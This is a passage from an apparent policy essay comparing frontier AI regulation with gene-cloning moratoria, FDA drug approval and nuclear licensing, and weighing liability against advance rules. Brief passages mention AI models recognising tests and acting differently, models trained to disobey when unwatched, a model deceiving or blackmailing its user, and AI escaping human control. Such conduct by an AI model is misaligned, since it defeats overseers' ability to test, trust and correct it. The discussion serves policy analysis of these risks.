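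They also had no products to sell yet, though there were some commercial motives. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter. Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already have billions of dollars in revenue and would lose customers to any rival that kept working during a pause.

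Critics object that the Asilomar organisers achieved consensus by leaving out the hardest subjects. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers feared alarmist reactions, though they knew that many participants worried about biological weapons. They excluded the subject on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covered it. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was expanding its secret weapons programme at the time.

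The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, says the organisers also kept out industrial and medical uses. She sees the meeting as a political event that served to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls. Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and he criticises its use as a model.

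The narrow agenda seems to have been essential. One of the non-scientists at Asilomar later brought many of its leaders back for an anniversary meeting. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he reports their consensus that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited the questions. Another anniversary meeting, in 2025, covered a much wider range of subjects, including biological weapons. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* describes an event with too many interests for it ever to have had one focused debate.

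Later attempts at restraint have had less success. Scientists asked for a moratorium on altering the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other scientists had known about his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Vermeer notes that even many signatories ignored it.

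He concludes that a moratorium on AI will probably fail without agreement on the risks. A narrower pause, such as one on publishing the weights of models that substantially help with making pathogens, would have a better chance. But it would need a body that could enforce it, because no AI funder has the power over companies that the NIH had over university laboratories.

### Medicines: two disasters and two laws

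In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company checked the flavour and appearance but not the safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. American law did not require safety tests, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to seize the product because the label wrongly called it an "elixir", a term for medicines that contained alcohol.

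Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could go ahead if the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days. In September 1960 a firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies, and it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, some of them from samples the company had given to doctors.

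Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The FDA now had to actively approve each drug, and it gained more control over human trials. The existing law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, so the new requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning for stricter drug laws before the scandal, which gave him the votes to pass them.

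Companies can experiment on people before they have proved that a drug is safe, but they must do so in steps:

- After laboratory and animal tests, a company sends its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial.
- In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose.
- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
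- In phase 3, researchers usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

Only about one drug in ten that enters phase 1 reaches the market. Trials put more people at risk only as the evidence improves. Even phase 3 cannot detect rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, found by dividing 3 by the number of patients). The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after approval and can order a drug off the market.

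### The cost of proving that drugs work

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law. He found that American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier trends in market size, he estimated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing out on new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on medicines.

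Other researchers replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had made them more careful everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. In the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. This suggests American regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, and something else caused the rest of the increase.

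A simple count also gives an ineffective drug the same weight as an effective one. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced before 1962 and rejected around 30 per cent as ineffective. Many of the rejected products had been on sale for years, although Peltzman believed doctors soon learned to avoid such drugs.

The harms he identified were still real. Patients who die while waiting for a good drug attract less attention than the victims of a bad one, so regulators have a strong incentive to be slow. AIDS activists made this argument forcefully in the 1980s. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, and required companies to finish the trials afterwards.

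An AI regulator would have the same incentive. If it delayed a model that could have helped researchers find a cure, few people would know what they had lost.

### Reactors: putting a number on risk

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor in the United States. The company must analyse possible accidents, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and show that the reactor would stay under control even if a piece of safety equipment also failed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) also cites a numerical standard that requires a design to keep the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core below once in 10,000 years.

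Nobody can observe a new design for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate how often its core would be damaged from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. This type of accident will damage the core once in 1,000 × 10,000 years, or 10 million years. The engineers repeat the calculation for other types of accident and add up the frequencies.

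The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, one tsunami knocked out almost all the backup generators, and three cores melted. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the American standard, though it includes old designs and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which could not have obtained an American licence.

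The NRC also aims to keep reactor risks below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans already face, as a footnote in *Affirmative safety* explains. If ordinary accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit for deaths in reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million a year. People sometimes misread this goal when they borrow it for AI. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), for example, describes it as a less than 0.1 per cent chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for people nearby.

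### Did licensing stop nuclear construction?

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and the cost of the reactors they finished rose severalfold. Critics blame regulators for repeatedly changing requirements during construction, which forced builders to tear out and replace finished work. They add that people died from the pollution of coal plants that reactors could have replaced.

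Others point out that demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while high interest rates made long projects ruinously expensive. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eash-Gates and co-authors (2020) traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

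Recent experience also suggests that licensing is only part of the problem. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but they opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. France, which also had regulators, built most of its reactors much faster, using a few standard designs that its builders could repeat for one state-owned customer.

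In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A deadline helps if slow reviews are the main obstacle, but much less if the builders lack experience.

The most relevant warning for AI is about rules that change midway. Methods for testing models change every few months, so a licensing agency would have to update its requirements often without making developers redo finished work each time.

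### Why a general model is harder to test

A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, so researchers can measure whether patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. A frontier model has no single use, so no one result can show that it is safe. Regulators could approve each use of a medical chatbot separately, but customers keep finding new uses for a general model.

Scale is another difficulty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 typical requests without a failure. Computers can run that many, which is an advantage over drug trials. But at that failure rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. The tests would also be a poor guide to how the model handles criminals, who search for unusual wording that gets past the safeguards.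 Drug trials don't have this problem, because a patient's body does not look for ways to make a drug fail.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers keep retraining their models and customers connect them to new tools.

Reactor engineers also know how often pumps fail and which failures lead to a meltdown, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network. *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that regulators cannot directly analyse or audit such systems against a rule, because their behaviour comes from training.

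Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A tester who gets a model to help plan an attack has proved that it can, but if the model doesn't help, a more skilful tester might still succeed. A developer still has a fairly strong argument that a weak model is safe to release if the model cannot do even the easy steps of a dangerous task. As models improve, developers lose that argument and have to show that their safeguards will hold, which is much harder.

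### Proposals to make AI developers prove safety

Wasil and colleagues want regulators to name the main risks from advanced AI and set a limit for each. Developers would then have to show that their work stays below the limits, as reactor companies do. As illustrations, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

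These numbers look more precise than they are. Wasil and colleagues do not specify whether the numbers apply to a year, a company or a single model. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 for each model, 1,000 models could together carry a risk of about 1 per cent. Developers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so they would have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

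Wasil and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence. One is behaviour in tests, including experiments in which a novice trains a model and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only how to please the novice. Another is the model's internal workings. Testers might receive 100 models, some of them trained to disobey when nobody was watching, and try to identify those without relying on differences in the models' answers. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They also want evidence about the company's security against theft, safety culture and emergency plans.

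*Taking control* is stricter. It would bar anyone from developing a model above a certain amount of computation without first providing evidence of safety. That would prevent accidents during training, but much of the evidence comes from testing the finished model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a strict duty to prove safety, though it concedes that conclusive safety arguments for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

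Judge and colleagues would keep the expert agency model, which has worked in aviation and nuclear power, but give the agency more tools. They recommend licences, the power to intervene quickly and, where possible, mathematical proof of how a system behaves. The agency would also need its own experts. Stein and co-authors, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest that private auditors could check companies' management and security while public bodies test for dangerous abilities.

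Some AI companies have promised to make a similar case voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined Anthropic's promise to show that it had reduced the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals to "acceptable levels", but found no definition of "acceptable". Unless someone else sets a limit, a company that wants to release a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. A drug company cannot make that decision itself, because the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

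The drug system's most useful feature for AI may be its phases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a duty to prove safety could encourage developers to release models in stages. A company might release a model first to its own staff, then to selected outside testers and later to paying customers, providing stronger evidence of safety at each stage. Publishing the weights would come last and require the strongest evidence.

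A staged system would still have gaps. The early phases of a drug trial mainly endanger volunteers, but a model that only employees use could still harm outsiders if it helped one of them break into a computer network. Drug trials usually take several years, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. The FDA can keep an unapproved foreign medicine out of American pharmacies, but no agency could easily stop Americans from downloading an untested model whose weights a foreign company had published.

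## The argument that governments should act only on misuse

Drug and reactor regulators require approval in advance, but supporters of acting only on misuse want governments to step in only after someone has misused AI. They often describe their position as regulating the use of AI instead of its development. That slogan conflates what a rule governs with when it applies.

### Four kinds of rule

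A rule can govern how companies develop AI or how people use it, and it can apply before any harm or only afterwards. Two American bills and ordinary criminal law provide examples of all four combinations.

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | California's SB 1047: developers of very large models write safety plans | California's SB 1047: the attorney general sues a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster |
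| **Use** | Texas's HB 1709: a bank assesses the risks before it uses AI to decide on loans | Criminal law: prosecutors charge a person who used AI to commit fraud |

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The bill addressed "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Texas legislature seriously considered HB 1709 until March 2025.

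Rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models. Under HB 1709, companies would have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance or education. The bill covered even AI used for small steps towards a decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Almost every company recruits staff, so such a rule could affect far more companies than a rule on frontier models, which only five to ten American firms build.

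The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) recommends treating AI as industrial countries treated electricity. They made separate rules for houses, toasters and other products rather than creating a ministry to write one code for everything with a motor or a battery. The essay also criticises the opposite extreme, citing cities that let Uber ignore their taxi licensing laws. Electricity is a good precedent for regulating uses separately, but it does not support waiting for harm, because building codes set out how a house must be wired before anyone moves in.

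Perault's comparisons have a similar weakness. He is right that no single law dictates how companies build computers, but before selling a computer, American manufacturers must show that it will not cause too much radio interference. Nobody needs a licence to make hammers, but people injured when a hammer breaks can sue the company over how it made the hammer.

### The case for waiting

Advocates of acting only on misuse point out that AI has more uses than any official could list, and that most of the wrongs people might commit with it are already illegal. Perault therefore wants governments to concentrate on enforcing existing laws, for example by training prosecutors to handle AI cases. He accepts new laws against risks for which there is evidence, if their benefits exceed their costs. His employer, a16z, invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules.

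Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the historical case to a House subcommittee. He argued that Europe's "regulate-first" policy treats inventors as guilty until proven innocent, while America's "try-first" policy in the 1990s made the United States the world leader in computing. The history of Internet policy gives his argument some support, although American firms had other advantages.

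Patel's political reason for banning destructive uses and leaving development alone is that he expects officials to abuse any broad power over AI. Dean Ball, who later worked on technology policy at the White House, raised a related worry in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written during the debate over SB 1047. He thought that groups whose jobs AI threatened would eventually use a regulator of models for their own purposes.

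There is also a general argument that penalizing harm after it happens is fairer and costs less than trying to prevent it with rules. Preventive rules burden every company they cover, even though the harm may never happen, while a court can wait until it knows the facts and penalize only those who did wrong.

Thierer supports some early measures. He wants the federal standards agency and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if Congress agrees. He also accepts, in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

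If a harm has to meet all five of Thierer's conditions, governments will rarely be able to use his exception in time. An engineered pandemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but until someone starts one, nobody can show that it is probable and immediate. Thierer could avoid this problem by letting the size of a harm make up for a lower probability, but he would then have to accept more precaution against pathogens than against fraud.

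### Whether existing law covers the wrong

Fraud laws still apply when a criminal uses AI, but convicting the criminal does not make the developer prevent the next case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to respond to each one, while the developer, who might be able to stop many of them at once, would have little or no duty to try. That rate would amount to 3.65 million frauds a year, more than four times the number of complaints that the FBI's Internet crime centre received in 2024.

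Supporters of acting only on misuse can reply that this calls for better-funded police, or perhaps a narrow duty on developers to block fraud, but not for licences. Ball expects punishment to remain the main way of dealing with crimes committed with AI, but he objects to leaving the whole burden on the police and the taxpayer.

Some dangerous conduct breaks no law. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released such a model to the public without warning, even though the release might have caused significant harm.

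Patel identifies a gap in the law on government surveillance. Americans have little constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, although the Supreme Court has made an exception for long-term phone location records. Officials can therefore buy and read a great deal of personal data without a warrant. They have lacked the staff to analyse it all, but AI could do that. Patel calls for legislation against mass surveillance, and so concedes that existing law is not enough.

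AI can also cause harm without anyone misusing it. A model might deceive or blackmail its own user because of a flaw in its training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users can rarely detect such a tendency. Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* adds that responsibility will become harder to assign as AI agents grow more independent. An agent may serve many people at once, or act on instructions so vague that nobody clearly ordered what it did.

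### What regulators can know in advance

Collingridge observed that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. SB 1047 supports this first half of his dilemma. The bill used training compute as a rough measure of danger, but around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could reason through a problem before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover.

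A later version of SB 1047 also covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost at once.

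But SB 1047's supporters were more wrong about which models would be dangerous than about what the danger would be. They warned that AI might help people carry out major cyberattacks, and two years later AI systems could break into well-defended networks in tests. A regulator may know enough to require tests for a particular danger even if it can't predict which model will pose it first.

Waiting also makes a technology harder to control, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how Anthropic tried to deal with both halves. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know how best to test for this. It feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the main risks. In 2025 it therefore supported laws that required developers only to disclose their safety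 procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

By June 2026, after Mythos, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory testing, like the testing of aircraft. He heads an AI company, so he has a stake in such rules. Still, it is reasonable to collect information first and write stricter rules later. A government that acted only on misuse would not even collect the information, because a duty to disclose tests applies before any harm occurs.

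### The burden on small companies

Many compliance costs are similar for firms of any size. A rule that costs $2 million a year to follow would take a fifth of a startup's $10 million budget but only 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion budget. Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Perault makes the same point about startups that cannot assign dozens of lawyers to a new law. The logic is sound, but he gives no figures for what AI rules would cost.

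Legislators can exempt small companies, which was the aim of the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. Some rules also take little work to follow. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

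In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball replies that officials may narrow an exemption later. One version of SB 1047 would have let a new state agency lower the compute threshold for modified versions of large models. The agency could then have regulated small firms that adapted such a model for schools or law offices. That risk is a good reason to put exemptions in the statute itself, but it does not show that every early rule will eventually burden startups. Rules on use, such as HB 1709, may affect many more of them.

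### Vague powers and political pressure

Patel thinks a government could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" to mean almost anything. Officials might call a model manipulative because it told users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, or a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance. His precedent is the Patriot Act of 2001, which allowed the collection of records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used it to justify collecting the phone records of nearly all Americans.

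Ball describes how an agency enforcing a law against AI disasters could end up protecting public schools from competition, without anyone intending it. Suppose parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils and staff. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who ask the new AI agency for help. The agency has found few catastrophic risks and wants to protect its budget, so it re-examines the developer's safety certificate, finds it inadequate and demands internal records. The legislature rewards the agency with wider powers.

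The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War supports this argument in part, because it shows that a government will use legal powers to pressure an AI company. But the department did not need a special AI law to do so. It relied on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing, and Patel reports that it also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, neither of which Congress wrote for AI.

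Patel thinks a purpose-built agency would make matters worse. Whether it would depends partly on how Congress limits its powers. Amodei would let the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. The first two areas are fairly specific, but officials would have much more freedom in judging loss of control.

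A reader of Ball's essay predicted that if no modest rules were in place, politicians would pass harsher and broader ones after a scandal. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to do the same. Patel accepts that some regulation is inevitable and admits he does not know how to design a system that would resist abuse.

Officials can also abuse laws that apply only after harm, for instance by prosecuting a company the president dislikes and ignoring its rivals. But a prosecutor must convince a court, while a licensing agency can stop a product by not deciding. Patel and Ball therefore have a strong case against broad licensing powers, but a weaker one against a duty to publish test results, which gives officials far less control over a company.

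### Shavell's conditions for relying on liability

Acting only on misuse also requires that someone can trace the harm, punish whoever caused it and compensate the victims. Companies that expect to pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, even without instructions from a regulator. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

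| Consideration | Liability does better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than officials | Developers know their models best, but governments have intelligence about terrorists and hostile states |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Likely for a single fraud, impossible for a pandemic |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue whoever is responsible | Poor when users are anonymous or have altered an open-weight model |
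| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Low for rare disasters, high for thousands of small frauds |

The first consideration partly supports Perault's side, because a developer usually understands its own model better than any official does. The second and third count against relying on liability for the worst harms. Shavell concludes in a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that combining them usually helps. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and companies take too little care when they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

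Limited wealth weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $4 million precaution would remove the risk.

- The expected harm is $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million, so society would gain $6 million on average from the precaution.
- The developer is worth $1 billion and cannot pay more than that. Its expected payment is $1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million.
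- The precaution would cost the developer $4 million and save it $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

The threat of damages alone would justify the precaution only if the developer were worth more than $4 billion. The largest AI companies are worth more than that, so in this example liability works least well on the startups that Perault wants to spare from regulation. No developer is rich enough to pay for greater harms. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, cost the world economy trillions of dollars and took lives that money could not restore.

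Even a developer that can pay for the harm it causes may skip precautions if it is likely to escape a lawsuit. If a developer could pay the full $10 billion, but victims could trace the harm to it only one time in four, its expected payment would fall to $2.5 million and it would still skip the precaution. A court could correct for this by awarding four times the damage, but a $40 billion award would bankrupt many companies, which again could not pay in full.

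In practice, companies also care about their reputations, and executives may fear prison. A government could require developers to carry insurance, as American law does for reactor operators, and insurers might insist on precautions. But compulsory insurance is itself a rule imposed before any harm occurs, and insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Regulators can make expensive mistakes too. If they misjudged the risk and ordered a $15 million precaution to prevent $10 million of expected harm, society would lose $5 million.

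### The evidence on hacking

Hacking is the best available test of the argument, because AI can already do it and security companies keep records of real attacks. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and nobody had planted a way in.

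Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

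The conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute tested versions with their cyber safeguards switched off. So the results do not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

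A government that acted only on misuse would not require OpenAI to keep those safeguards on. OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep them anyway, but its safeguards would not protect anyone from an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Records of real attacks are more reassuring. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

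VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year support the same conclusion. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3 per cent. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent. If criminals had been using AI to find many new flaws before defenders did, this share should have risen. VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, concluded that, so far, frontier models were more likely to help defenders.

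The problem can grow even if the percentage stays stable. If 1.4 per cent applied to both annual totals, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 to 1,400. Garrity's data suggest slower growth, at least in the first weeks after publication. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days in the first half of 2026, a number that had held steady. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, so defenders had less time to fix flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

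These statistics count flaws rather than the damage attackers cause. A single flaw can let criminals into thousands of companies, and AI can also help with fraudulent emails that exploit no software flaw. It is also unclear why attackers have not done more. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, many of which used it to find and repair flaws. Such precautions may partly explain the low rate of exploitation, and if so, that rate is poor evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

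Supporters of waiting can fairly say that the predicted wave of attacks had not appeared in VulnCheck's figures by November 2026. The AISI tests show that the means to cause one exist and became available within a few model releases. These findings are compatible because a model can be capable of attacks that people have not yet used it to carry out.

### Rules for the companies that build frontier models

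Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the largest developers as companies instead of regulating each model or use. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what the law should require.

Some compare AI developers with banks because AI models, unlike medicines, keep changing after release. A bank's mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. People likewise depend on an AI developer's continuing work to keep its models secure.

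Supervising a company would also cover dangers that rules on individual models miss. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it.

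This proposal answers the complaint about startups well, because few of them spend anywhere near $1 billion. Legislators would also have less need to predict which technical method will produce the next dangerous model. But a developer that spent less could still build a dangerous model, and the threshold would miss a small firm that modified someone else's open-weight model. Patel's worry about political pressure also remains, because the regulator would have broad power over half a dozen named companies and could use it to threaten them.

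To address political pressure, Ball proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competing private bodies handle much of the oversight. The government would license these bodies, and developers could choose to join one and meet its safety standards. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. This would separate safety checks from politicians but weaken the threat of damages. The plan is worthwhile only if the private standards prevent more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have. Because developers would prefer lenient bodies, Ball includes safeguards against the bodies competing by lowering their standards.

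### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock agree with Thierer that heavy regulation now would probably do more harm than good, but they disagree that governments can simply wait. They think his position makes sense only for someone who doubts that AI will become extremely powerful. Almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction, and AI could one day have comparable military importance. By then it would be too late to start recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models, because that takes years.

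They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now and prepare to write good ones. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Independent auditors would later check whether companies followed their policies. Employees who warned officials about a serious danger would have legal protection, even if their employer had broken no law. California's law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks only if their job includes managing those risks, so an engineer in another department might not be protected.

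Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, because a 5 per cent chance of improving how such a powerful technology arrives would justify the cost. This goes too far, because the value of a measure depends on how much it improves the outcome and on what else the money could do. But most of their proposals are cheap, and the case for them does not depend on unlimited spending.

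Deciding when to move from preparation to stricter rules is harder. If officials wait until everyone agrees that AI is dangerous, they face the same dilemma as before. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically under conditions agreed in advance. For example, a law might require stronger security once any model can break into a well-defended test network without help. GPT-6.2 Astra would arguably have met that condition in December 2026.

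Such a rule would need careful design. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if it brings new legal duties. Someone other than the developer would have to run the decisive tests, and a government without its own experts could not easily tell whether those tests were good.

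## United States policy on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026: from waiting to intervening

The second Trump administration began close to the position that government should act only on misuse, so its record is a practical test of the argument. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Less than 17 months later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, although officials had not reported any attack using either model.

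### Removing rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also led to a proposal that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained such models. Neither measure let officials stop a model's release.

After the repeal, states kept writing their own rules, and California passed a law on frontier models that September. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to override state rules on AI development. The framework did not propose a new federal regulator.

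Even in this period, the government continued to test AI models as well as waiting for crimes to occur. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the federal standards agency access to their major new models before and after release.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The policy began to change after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first. Trump declined to sign a first draft of a new executive order because he found it too regulatory, but he signed a revised version on 2 June. According to a comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the main difference was that a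 review period had been cut from 90 days to 30.

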